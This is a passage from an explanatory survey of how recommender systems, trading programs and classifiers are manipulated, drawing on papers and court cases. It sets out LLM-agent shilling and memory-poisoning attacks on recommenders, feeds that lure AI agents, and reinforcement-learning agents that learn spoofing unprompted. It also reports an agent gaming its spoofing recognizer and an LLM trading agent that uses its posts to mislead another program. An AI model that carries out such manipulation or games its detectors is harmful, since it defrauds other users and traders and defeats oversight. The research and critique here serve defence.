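3. **Act like a customer.** The recommender shows each agent batches of other items. The agent picks some that suit its persona, looks up its own past ratings and reviews of similar items along with its most recent ones, and rates the new items consistently with them.
4. **Spread the target's features.** Before posting a review of another item, the agent adds features that the item shares with the target. If the target is a large gaming screen, a review of a game controller might mention how immersive the experience is.

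The last step affects recommenders that learn from review text. If reviews of many products mention the same qualities as the target, the system may predict that people who like those products would also like the target.

The researchers tested Agent4SR on Amazon data for books, car products and pet supplies. The datasets had 3,441, 2,700 and 880 real users, and the researchers added 5% as many fake users, or about 172, 135 and 44. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Two of the recommenders learned from ratings alone, and two also used reviews. This table shows how often the target appeared in users' top ten, averaged over ten randomly chosen targets, with the result of the best earlier attack in brackets.

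| Recommender | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only, NMF | 18.91% (18.86%) | 6.18% (3.20%) | 9.34% (11.60%) |
| Ratings only, NeuNMF | 5.48% (4.38%) | 2.25% (1.42%) | 18.85% (15.75%) |
| With reviews, combined early | 1.12% (0.74%) | 0.32% (0.28%) | 2.69% (2.32%) |
| With reviews, combined late | 0.63% (0.57%) | 0.31% (0.33%) | 2.10% (2.05%) |

Agent4SR did best in ten of the twelve comparisons, but its lead was often small. It nearly doubled the best earlier result for car products on one recommender but made almost no difference for books on the same one. No earlier attack was best in every case, so an attacker who could not test them in advance would benefit from a method that did fairly well in most. The effect on recommenders that used reviews was under 3% in absolute terms for every dataset.

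To see which steps mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and repeated the attack on the book recommender that combined reviews and ratings early. The target's share of top-ten lists fell from 1.12% to 0.78% either with random personas or without the spreading of features, and to 0.72% without written reviews. Users who had rated few items were more easily influenced, probably because the recommender had less genuine information about them.

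Two detection programs, one trained on labelled examples and one not, identified Agent4SR's accounts less successfully than those of any earlier attack. Most such detectors examine ratings, though, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether an operator could recognise the reviews as fake. A group of new accounts that praise the same few qualities across unrelated products might stand out to a detector that analyses text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have begun to use language models to estimate how likely a user is to be fake.

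All of these tests ran on research datasets, not live platforms. The researchers had to simulate which items the recommender would show each agent, based on popularity. The fake accounts also faced no identity checks, purchase requirements or limits on new accounts. On a platform with 100 million users, 5% would be five million accounts. Agent4SR makes convincing accounts easier to write, but the tests did not measure the cost of opening and maintaining enough of them.

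### Recommenders with written memories

Some experimental recommenders are built from language-model agents. Each user and each product has a memory written in ordinary language, and the system rewrites both after a purchase to reflect what it has learned. The product's memory then influences how the system interprets the next buyer's preferences.

In *Virus Cascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how far a false claim could spread in such a system. They gave one artificial user a memory containing four rare phrases, let it take part in a single round of interactions and then removed it. The share of the 100 ordinary users with at least one of the phrases in their memories rose from 2% after the first round to 38% by the fifth. In a comparison run without the artificial user, the phrases appeared only 2% of the time.

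The researchers then built an attack that needed no direct access to any memory. A seller rewrote the target product's description to include reasons why people liked popular products, and a few fake users bought popular items before buying the target. There were at most 5% as many fake users as real ones, and each made no more than six interactions. Across six tests, the target reached the top 20 for an average of 38.4% of users, compared with 19.9% for the strongest earlier attack in each test. Each ranking had only 100 candidates, so reaching the top 20 was far easier than it would be in a large shop.

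This kind of poisoning could be harder to clean up than false ratings. An operator can remove a fake user's ratings from a conventional recommender and retrain it, but here the claim had already entered other users' memories in new wording before the researchers removed its source.

### Feeds that draw in AI agents

Shilling attacks are traditionally meant to influence human customers. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) studies an attack on an AI agent that manages somebody's social media account. The attacker publishes posts and relies on the agent's own likes to train the recommender, so it doesn't need fake users.

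They used a simulated social network called OASIS, in which the recommender scores each post as:

score = P × (1 + H)

P is the similarity between the post and the user's profile, and H is the average similarity between the post and the five posts the user liked most recently. Suppose an ordinary post needs P = 0.8 to qualify for the feed. A planted post with P = 0.6 does not qualify at first. If the agent has just liked five nearly identical planted posts, however, H is about 1 for the next one, and its score is about 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

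Xing and colleagues assume that ordinary posts resemble the planted ones only to the extent that both resemble the profile. For an ordinary post with P = 0.8, H is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and its score is 0.8 × 1.48, or about 1.18. The planted post ranks higher despite being less relevant to the user. More generally, if ordinary posts need a similarity of c to qualify, planted posts can outrank them with any P above c/(2 − c²), which is about 0.59 in this example.

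The agent can't like posts it never sees, so the attacker has to lead it to them gradually. The first group of planted posts closely matches the profile. Each later group matches it a little less, but is similar enough to the previous group to benefit from the agent's likes on that group. The attacker can publish all the groups at once, since the recommender will tend to show them in the intended order.

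In the experiment, each of 50 simulated users browsed for 400 rounds among 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones. The attack worked on agents based on all six language models. Posts from the last group first filled half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model. Between 48 and 68 planted posts entered the candidate pool even though they were not similar enough to the profile to qualify on similarity alone, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of them.

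The attack shifted the feed even though agents using GPT-5.4-nano liked the planted posts at roughly the same rate as ordinary posts. It also did not depend on the agent's memory. The researchers repeated the test with OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal AI agents, and started a new session in every round. Planted posts still took up much of the feed because the recommender stored the record of past likes, so clearing the agent's memory would not have helped its owner.

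The conditions favoured the attacker, however, because one in eleven posts was planted, all of them for the same user, and the recommender ignored how new or popular a post was. When the researchers planted only the last group, without the gradual build-up, its posts still reached 40 of the 50 users. Adding the earlier groups extended this to all 50. The researchers measured what the agents saw and liked, but did not test whether a feed can steer an agent's later decisions.

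### What a recommender learns from AI agents

An honest AI agent can also affect a recommender simply because it behaves differently from a person. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) examined this on Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 on which only AI agents can post. Like Reddit, it is organised into topic forums. The data covered ten weeks, 175,000 agents, 2.4 million posts and almost a million comments.

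The researchers trained nine recommendation methods on the first nine weeks and asked them to predict which new forums each agent would join in the tenth. Simply suggesting the ten most popular forums found an average of 2.3% of those an agent joined. Item-based collaborative filtering, which suggests forums that tend to attract the same agents, found 2.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Methods that tried to model each agent did worse:

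- Matrix factorization, which learns a list of numbers to represent each agent's tastes, found 1.5%.
- Comparing agents with similar histories also found 1.5%.
- Matching forums to the content of an agent's past posts found 0.6%.

Many agents have a short public description of their persona, such as a lobster exploring the world of AI. A method that used only these descriptions found just 0.1% of the forums, and adding them to the better methods did not consistently improve the results. An agent that described itself as interested in cryptocurrency did not reliably join forums about it.

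The scores were low partly because there was little data, as most agents had used very few of the about 5,000 forums. But personalization did not catch up even for agents with long histories. Among those with at least 100 interactions, matrix factorization found 0.24% of new forums and item-based filtering found 0.84%. Predictions also didn't get worse when the researchers left a gap of up to four weeks between training and testing, whereas human tastes usually drift.

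This suggests that the agents had weak individual preferences, but the test was biased because it counted only forums that an agent had not used before. It would have missed the clear, stable preference of an agent that returned to the same three forums every day. The researchers also could not see the agents' private instructions, or which posts they had read without replying. Agents with better long-term memory might behave more like individuals.

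If the result applies more widely, platforms that serve people have a reason to separate agents' activity from human activity before training on it. Li and colleagues warn that a recommender trained on a mixture of the two could become worse at recognising personal tastes and rely more on popularity. Accuracy tests could also mislead, because a personalised method might score badly on agents but work well for people.

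A greater reliance on popularity could also make fake accounts more effective. In the kettle example, a fake account affected Ana's recommendations only to the extent that its ratings resembled hers. A list of the most popular products gives every account's activity the same influence over what everyone sees, so an attacker doesn't need to invent a persona. On Moltbook, counting votes on posts raised the popularity method's score from 2.3% to 5.3%. Votes are therefore useful information about honest agents, but a group of fake agents can easily supply them.

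### Fake listeners

Some of the clearest real cases of automated fake users come from music streaming, although most of these schemes aim to collect royalties. Streaming services pay for plays, so fake listening can earn money even if no real person ever receives a recommendation because of it.

In September 2024, US prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with fraud. According to the indictment, Smith obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and used bots to stream them billions of times, which brought in more than $10 million in royalties. At one stage, he allegedly had 1,040 accounts that could each play about 636 songs a day, which would earn about $3,300 a day at half a cent per play. Spreading the plays over a huge catalogue kept the count for each song low enough to avoid attention. AI mainly supplied the catalogue, since simple bots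 can play songs.

Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that by October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. Fake plays can mislead a recommender as a side effect, because they look like evidence that people enjoy a song. Deezer limits this by excluding fully AI-generated tracks from its recommendations. The exclusion doesn't address fake plays of songs by human musicians, and it also affects AI-generated songs that have real listeners.

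### Auditors with agent-run accounts

Researchers outside a platform use fake accounts to find out how its recommender treats people. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 such accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024, around the US presidential election. They created 14 personas from census data and surveys of political attitudes, and assigned each to 80 accounts. GPT-4o read every post in an account's feed and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

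This design separates a user's behaviour from the user's profile, which is difficult with human volunteers. An older volunteer may see different posts from a younger one because of their age or because they click on different things. In the audit, all 80 accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions. Twenty served as a baseline, and each of the other three groups of 20 differed from it in one respect: apparent age, gender or location. If one group consistently saw different posts from the baseline, the platform was probably responding to that difference.

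Each account also read both of X's feeds, the algorithmic one and the chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts. The algorithmic feed contained a larger share of toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts, but not a significantly larger share of left-leaning ones. Age, gender and location had almost no effect on average, although they changed what some personas saw. The algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the ranking.

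The auditors' accounts posted nothing, which limited their effect on other users, but their likes and follows still entered X's data. To X, an audit would look much like the early stages of a shilling attack, because in both cases one party controls many accounts that each act out an invented persona. X could ask auditors to register their accounts, but it could then show those accounts a different feed from the one ordinary users receive.

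## Trading programs misled by other traders since 2007

A market maker is a trader that offers to both buy and sell the same share throughout the day. It sells at a slightly higher price than it buys and earns the difference, called the spread. When the market maker is a program, a rival who works out how it sets its prices can make trades that move those prices, then profit from the change.

### The Timber Hill case

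In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders misled a program that the broker Timber Hill ran on the Oslo stock exchange. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They did not know each other, but each noticed by watching orders and trades that the program raised its buying and selling prices after a purchase and lowered them after a sale, regardless of how many shares were traded.

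The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes three phases in a method that traders used to mislead a trading program. The trader bought a large block of shares at the program's normal price, pushed the price up with several small purchases, and then sold all the shares back to the program.

| Trade | Program's buying price afterwards | Program's selling price afterwards |
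|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 99 | 101 |
| Trader buys 1,000 shares at 101 | 100 | 102 |
| Trader buys 10 at 102 | 101 | 103 |
| Trader buys 10 at 103 | 102 | 104 |
| Trader buys 10 at 104 | 103 | 105 |
| Trader buys 10 at 105 | 104 | 106 |
| Trader sells 1,000 at 104 | 103 | 105 |
| Trader sells 40 at 103 | 102 | 104 |

The trader pays 105,140 kroner and receives 108,120, a profit of 2,980 before fees. The trader makes three kroner on each of the first 1,000 shares and has to buy only 40 more to raise the price enough. If the program had raised its prices by one krone per 1,000 shares bought, the four small purchases would have added only 0.04 kroner, and the trader would have lost money on the spread.

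The method also worked in reverse, starting with a sale. It needed shares that few other people traded, and the traders had to finish within minutes, before someone else disturbed the pattern. They sometimes lost money, but one made 243,000 kroner before fees in 42 episodes and the other about 156,000 in 30.

Prosecutors argued that the traders wanted to move the price, not to own the shares, and that their orders therefore signalled demand that did not exist. Oslo's district court convicted both men in October 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

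All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the wording of the law against market manipulation, because they gave misleading signals and produced an artificial price. But the majority held, with some doubt, that the law had an unwritten exception for conduct that lawmakers had not meant to punish. Expert witnesses had said that the market generally accepted such trading. The men had given no false information and had traded on a small scale, and their method had little potential to harm the wider market. Their trading also removed an inefficiency, since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way.

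The majority added that a firm might sensibly choose a simple program and accept some losses to traders who worked out how it behaved, because a better program could cost more than it saved. The judges in the majority were reluctant to use criminal law to stop investors from adapting to a pattern that a firm had programmed in advance.

The two dissenting judges rejected the argument that the men had simply outwitted a bad trader. They reasoned that a person who traded like the program would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program would continue until its owners discovered the fault. This had allowed the men to create artificial prices for months. The dissenters thought the men should have reported the weakness to the financial regulator.

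### A profit-seeking agent learns to spoof

Larsen and Veiby found Timber Hill's weakness by observation. Researchers have since tested whether trading software can discover manipulation by itself, mainly spoofing and pump and dump. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts them, usually to create a false impression of supply or demand. The United States banned it in 2010. Pump and dump means making false or exaggerated claims about a share one owns to raise its price, then selling it.

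Spoofing works on traders who read the order book, the list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. The spoofer places many offers to buy. These traders then expect the price to rise, so they buy, which raises it. The spoofer sells to them at the higher price and withdraws the offers.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presented an early model in which a learning program had ready-made manipulative actions, and studied when they would be profitable. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), an agent had only ordinary actions, such as buying, selling, offering to buy slightly below the current price and cancelling orders. It learned by trial and error, and its reward was the profit on each completed trade minus small transaction costs. It traded in a simulated market with 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the order book.

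Byrd had already trained a neural network to recognise spoofing, using examples from a hand-written spoofing program and from honest traders in the same simulated market. The network scored sequences of 20 consecutive actions by one trader from 0 to 1, with higher scores for sequences that looked more like spoofing. In a test on about 520,000 new sequences, it made 37 mistakes.

Byrd then used this recognizer to steer the agent in two ways. The first reduced the agent's reward, multiplying the profit from a trade by 1 minus the recognizer's score. A gain of $1,000 after behaviour that scored 0.8 would count as only $200. The second checked each possible action before the agent chose, and made the agent less likely to pick one that would make its recent history look like spoofing.

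| Agent | Average recognizer score | Agent's average daily profit | Average daily result of order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Free to cancel orders | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Steered through its rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Steered through its choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The unsteered agent discovered spoofing although nobody had told it to spoof or shown it how. Steering lowered its recognizer score by at least 90% and left it with about a third of its profit.

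The steered agents still earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not cancel orders, and the order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much to them. Byrd attributes the profit to the agents' greater freedom of action. They may instead have found a form of manipulation that the recognizer missed, since it had learned from only one family of spoofing strategies. When an agent trains against a recognizer, the recognizer's score becomes a proxy that the agent can game. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the recognizer detects. He also describes earlier work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing program learned to avoid detection by disguising its orders as market making.

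### Finding manipulation from limited data

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a market with a weakness like Timber Hill's. Each trade of v shares moves the price by θ × v^δ, where θ scales the effect and δ controls how it grows with the size of the trade. The program in Oslo, which ignored the number of shares, would correspond to δ = 0. The study used δ = 0.1, so a trade of 20 shares moves the price only 1.35 times as far as a trade of one. Twenty separate purchases of one share therefore raise the price about 15 times as far as a single sale of 20 shares lowers it.

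The trader also pays a temporary cost of κ × v per share, which makes large trades expensive. If δ were 1 and the price moved in proportion to the number of shares, the model's expected profit from buying and selling back would be (θ/2 − κ) × Σv², summed over all trades. With the values of θ and κ in the study, this is always a loss. Manipulation is possible because small trades move the price disproportionately.

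The agent made 21 trades in each round and had to start and finish with no shares. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for the first 20 trades and sell everything in the last. When random price movements were small or moderate, it made a small but statistically significant average profit over 1,000 new rounds. A competing method started with the correct equation but had to estimate θ, δ and κ from 500 sample orders, and it lost money on average. With 5,000 sample orders, it beat the agent in the market with the smallest random movements.

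The researchers based the highest level of random movement on real Microsoft share prices, and at that level the agent's profit was not distinguishable from zero. A weakness that exists in theory can therefore be worth little to a trader in a real market.

The agent's reward may also explain part of its behaviour. The formula rewarded it for buying at every step, and the rules forced it to sell at the end, so an agent that pursued only the immediate reward would have traded in a similar way. When the researchers reversed the sign in the formula, the agent sold first. Byrd's experiment is better evidence that software can discover manipulation, because the reward in that experiment was the profit from completed trades.

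### Misleading a program that reads social media

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), an agent could influence other traders through social media posts as well as trades. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1. Software turned the number into a description of mood, such as "extremely negative", and a small language model wrote a post about the stock in that mood. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its holdings. It had no information about what either output meant.

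The target was a simple program that traded about once a minute on the sentiment of recent posts. It sampled the feed, labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, and added up the confidence scores for each label separately. One post labelled positive with 90% confidence and two labelled negative with 60% and 50% confidence would give totals of 0.9 positive and 1.1 negative, so the program would trade as if the price were about to fall.

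Byrd replayed five trading days of real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund. Another language model had written more than 500,000 posts based on those orders to fill the feed. Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent could affect the other program only by trading, and 180 in which it could also post.

| Average daily result across the nine symbols | Agent could only trade | Agent could trade and post |
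|---|---|---|
| Trading agent | $533 | $803 |
| Program that read posts | −$17.30 | −$19.75 |

When the agent posted, its average profit rose by about 50% and the other program's losses grew by about 14%. Although nobody had instructed the agent to do so, Byrd concludes that it had learned to use the tone of its posts to push the other program into trades that benefited the agent.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the results varied widely. For most symbols, the standard deviation of the agent's daily profit was more than $1,000, and its average profit fell for two of the nine symbols. If the trials were independent, the $270 improvement would have a standard error of about $200, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Comparing the same trading days in both conditions might give a more precise answer, but Byrd does not report such a test.

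The agent also gained far more than its target lost. The target's losses grew by only $2.45 a day, so if the agent's improvement was real, most of its extra $270 must have come from trading with the replayed orders, which could not react to its posts. A third condition, with the tone of the agent's posts chosen at random, would have helped to show whether its choice of tone mattered.

Byrd measured both results on the trading periods the agent had practised on. In an earlier test without the other program, the agent's average profit fell from more than $500 on practised periods to about $20 on new ones. The target followed a fixed rule, so it could not learn to distrust the feed, much as Timber Hill's program could not learn from its losses. Byrd suggests replacing the target with a learning agent, which might start to ignore the feed if the manipulation became too strong.

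### Baiting bots on Ethereum

The Peraire-Bueno case involved real trading bots and much larger sums. It took place on Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. Computers called validators check new transactions and add them to the ledger in blocks. Some bots monitor pending trades. When a bot detects a large purchase, it buys first, which raises the price the other buyer pays, and sells immediately after the large purchase pushes the price up further. Traders call this a sandwich attack.

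US prosecutors alleged that in April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at MIT, used a bait-and-switch to take $25 million from trading bots in 12 seconds. They ran a validator and exploited a bug in MEV-Boost, software that most Ethereum validators use. Offering bait that a bot's trading rule would accept is gaming, but exploiting the bug is closer to intrusion because it depended on a fault in the software that handled the blocks.

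A jury failed to agree on a verdict in 2025. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, which spares them a second trial. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she ruled that prosecutors had not shown any material misrepresentation, which a wire fraud conviction requires. The brothers had entered false values in some fields of a message to a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. But *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that those values had no effect on what the relay did.

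*Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Clarke called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment" without the safeguards of a regulated market. She also said she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or had broken laws they were not charged under. The ruling therefore gives limited protection to someone who baits trading programs on a stock exchange, where specific rules against manipulation apply.

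### Intent when the instruction was only to make money

The usual definitions of spoofing and pump and dump depend on what the trader intended. Byrd's 2022 study considers a firm that tells an agent only to maximize profit and does not foresee that the agent will learn to spoof. Under guidance from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd infers that accidental spoofing by an agent may not currently break the law, even though it harms other traders in the same way as deliberate spoofing does.

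On this reading, a firm might escape liability even if it took no precautions despite knowing that trading agents sometimes learn to spoof. Its position would probably be weaker if it had seen its own agent spoofing and left it running, because it would be choosing to let the spoofing continue.

Norway's rules, which came from a 2003 European directive, instead focus mainly on the effect of the trades. Norway's Supreme Court explains that lawmakers expected intent to be hard to prove, and that trading can count as manipulation even if nobody intended it. Under such a rule, a firm could not defend itself simply by pointing to its harmless instruction.

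A rule based on effects also covers ordinary trading. An investor who splits a large order into small ones to avoid raising the price gives a misleading signal about demand, yet the judges agreed that lawmakers had not meant to punish this. The majority used its unwritten exception to separate acceptable trades from criminal ones, and it treated the day traders' clear intention to move the price as a factor against them. Intent therefore still mattered, and a court would face the same question about an agent's intent.

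Byrd prefers to put a duty on firms before any harm occurs, with regulators recommending or requiring that firms train their agents with a set of recognizers for unwanted behaviour. Tsaknaki and colleagues also want safeguards in the design of markets and in the rewards that firms give their agents. Requiring firms to train with recognizers avoids the need to prove intent, but a firm could technically comply by using a recognizer that misses most manipulation.

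An agent's record of trades could also help a court judge what its strategy relied on. Byrd's unsteered agent occasionally lost very large amounts, probably when other traders accepted offers it was using to spoof. A strategy that profits when its offers go unaccepted and loses heavily when someone accepts them looks like spoofing, whatever instructions the agent was given. This would be evidence about the agent's behaviour, but not about what the firm knew.

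Posts written by agents can contain false statements, which the Ethereum case lacked. In Byrd's 2025 experiment, one post falsely claimed that traders had sold 10,000 Apple shares within minutes. The trading agent had chosen only the post's tone, and the language model had invented the sale. In a similar real case, prosecutors could point to a false statement but would still have to show that a person intended to deceive.

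## When a learning system can be exploited: theory and a test in Go

Timber Hill's program lost money because it followed a fixed rule that other traders could work out. Many deployed optimizers keep learning, so they might detect an exploit and correct for it. Since 2004, theorists have studied when this happens. In most of their models, one party sets a rule or learns over time, and the other knows something about the first and picks the most profitable response.

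### Spam filtering as a game

An ordinary spam filter is trained on past messages, on the assumption that future ones will look similar. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) dropped this assumption in *Adversarial Classification* and treated filtering as a game. The filter's operator gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, while the spammer gains from each message that gets through but loses something with each change made to disguise a message.

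They solved for one move by the spammer and one reply by the filter. They first worked out which changes would get spam past a standard filter with the least effort, then built a second filter that allows for those changes. Suppose the standard filter gives a message 3 points for the word "prize" and 2 for "free", and blocks anything that scores 5. A spammer can get through by dropping "free". The second filter is more likely to block a message containing only "prize", because it may originally have contained both words. In tests on email, this approach did much better than the standard filter against a spammer who made the best possible changes. But the operator has to know how much effort each change takes the spammer, and the approach assumes that the spammer is still responding to the old filter.

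A real spammer usually can't see a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many test messages such a spammer would need to find a disguise that changes the spam only a little. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and learns only whether each new test gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that a fairly small number of tests is enough for linear filters, which add up a weighted score and compare it with a threshold.

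If the features vary continuously, the spammer can start with the accepted message and change it towards the blocked one until the decision flips. Repeating this for each feature shows how much weight the filter gives it. Each test can halve the range where the flipping point could lie, so ten tests locate it to within about a thousandth of the original range, and a filter with 100 features might take roughly 1,000 tests. If costs rise in proportion to the size of a change, the lowest-cost disguise alters only the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost. The spammer can therefore get as close as desired to the lowest possible cost.

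When features are either present or absent, like words, and every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek's method finds a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. These guarantees mean that secrecy does little to protect a simple filter if attackers can test it freely, though they don't automatically cover more complicated filters. The agent selling the kettle used a cruder version of the same method when it compared the weights of keywords and clicks.

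### Strategic classification

Unlike spammers, many of the people a classifier judges do not want it to fail. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that early models treated one side's gain as the other's loss. This describes college admissions poorly, because a good student and a good college both benefit if the student gets in.

One example is the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this number to select pupils, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The school would then need a rule that works even after parents have responded to it.

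In strategic classification, the operator first publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A person with features x then changes them to whichever features x′ give the highest value of:

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. The operator wants the final decisions to match what people deserved on their original features.

Suppose an exam is scored from 0 to 100, candidates deserve to pass if their honest score is at least 70, and passing is worth 1 to everyone. If faking a point costs 0.1, candidates will fake up to ten points to pass, assuming they go ahead when they would just break even. An eleventh point would bring the cost above the benefit. A pass mark of 70 therefore lets in everyone with an honest score of 60 or more. The operator can correct this by raising the mark to 80, which only candidates with an honest score of at least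 70 will reach.

| Cost of faking a point | Most points worth faking | Pass mark | Lowest honest score that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

If the cost falls to 0.02, candidates will fake up to 50 points. With a mark of 70, the exam now rejects only people with honest scores below 20. The operator would need a mark of 120 to correct this, but the scale ends at 100, and even a mark of 100 admits everyone with an honest score of 50 or more. The exam is the same, but the lower cost of faking has made it nearly useless. This is the main risk when AI agents make it easier to produce a convincing application or review.

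The exam is simple because it has only one feature. Hardt and colleagues extended the approach to many features by assuming that costs are "separable", meaning that they take the form:

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

Each starting point x has a number, c₁(x), each destination has another, and the cost of moving is the difference between them. Everyone outside the set of features the operator accepts will aim for the destination in the set with the lowest cost. Whether a person can get there at an acceptable cost depends only on c₁(x), so the operator's choice of a set reduces to picking one cutoff. Hardt and colleagues proved that with such costs, an algorithm can efficiently learn a nearly optimal classifier from labelled examples.

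They proved that for general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. No efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

The operator also has to know how much gaming costs. To test how much errors in these cost estimates matter, the researchers used data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute. Removing a link to malicious software, for example, is expensive because it defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when the estimates were partly wrong and there was only a little gaming. But the gaming followed their model, so the test did not show how real spammers would respond.

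### Who pays for a stricter rule

Raising the pass mark to 80 restored the exam's accuracy, but it made it harder for some deserving candidates to pass. Someone with an honest score of 72 used to pass without effort and now has to fake eight points at a cost of 0.8. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the "social burden" as the minimum cost a qualified person must incur to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people.

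If the honest scores of qualified candidates are spread evenly between 70 and 100, a third of them fall below the new mark. These candidates spend an average of 0.5, which raises the social burden from zero to about 0.17. Milli and colleagues proved that, in their model, the social burden must rise whenever an operator becomes more accurate than it would be with the rule designed for honest applicants. The most accurate rule also imposes the largest burden of any rule an operator would sensibly consider.

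The burden may be very uneven. Suppose a second group has the same honest scores but a cost of 0.2 for each faked point. Its social burden is twice as high, about 0.33. Members of this group will fake at most five points, so the mark of 80, which is perfectly accurate for the first group, now fails qualified candidates with honest scores from 70 to 74. Milli and colleagues give the example of a social media company looking for influencers, where wealthy people can buy followers and others have to attract them. Access to a capable AI agent could create a similar difference.

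A group can also be at a disadvantage because its qualified members start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, the researchers found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the score needed for a loan would therefore increase the burden more for creditworthy black applicants. The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers assumed that each extra point is equally hard to gain. They recommend choosing a cutoff between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximizes accuracy, depending on how serious mistakes are on each side.

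### Retraining on data the model has changed

An operator often doesn't know how hard its model is to game and simply retrains it on recent data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied when repeated retraining settles on a stable model. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts, as when a navigation app reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it. Strategic classification is a special case. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that the general theory does not model what people want and only assumes that their data change smoothly as the model changes.

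If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, each retraining picks the model that would have made the smallest errors on the latest data:

θ(next) = the θ that minimizes the average loss on D(θ(current))

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, give a short proof that repeated retraining always reaches a single stable model if:

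ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. β measures how strongly a shift in the data affects the slope of the loss, which training uses to adjust the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and when it is high, the loss rises quickly away from the best model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero when εβ/γ is below 1.

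Suppose an exam board sets each year's pass mark at the previous year's average score, the number that minimizes the average squared error. For this loss β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. If candidates fake another half a point for each extra point on the mark, the average might be 40 + 0.5 × mark. Starting from 70, the mark rises to 75, 77.5 and 78.75, and approaches 80. If they fake 1.2 points instead, the average might be 1.2 × mark − 14. A mark of 70 would then be stable, but a board that starts at 75 moves to 76, 77.2 and 78.6, further from 70 each year.

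A model can be stable while people are still gaming it. At a mark of 80, the board's new data match its rule exactly, even though part of every score may be fake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model generates do not contradict it. Another rule might do better once people had adapted to it, but the operator can't learn this from data produced under the current rule.

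Retraining can fail to find a stable model when ε exceeds γ/β. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding even an approximately stable model is then, in general, as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would change alone. Researchers know of no efficient method for computing one. The problem becomes this hard just above the threshold, and it remains so even with a squared loss and data that shift linearly. They also showed that, in strategic classification, finding a rule that no small change would improve can be intractable.

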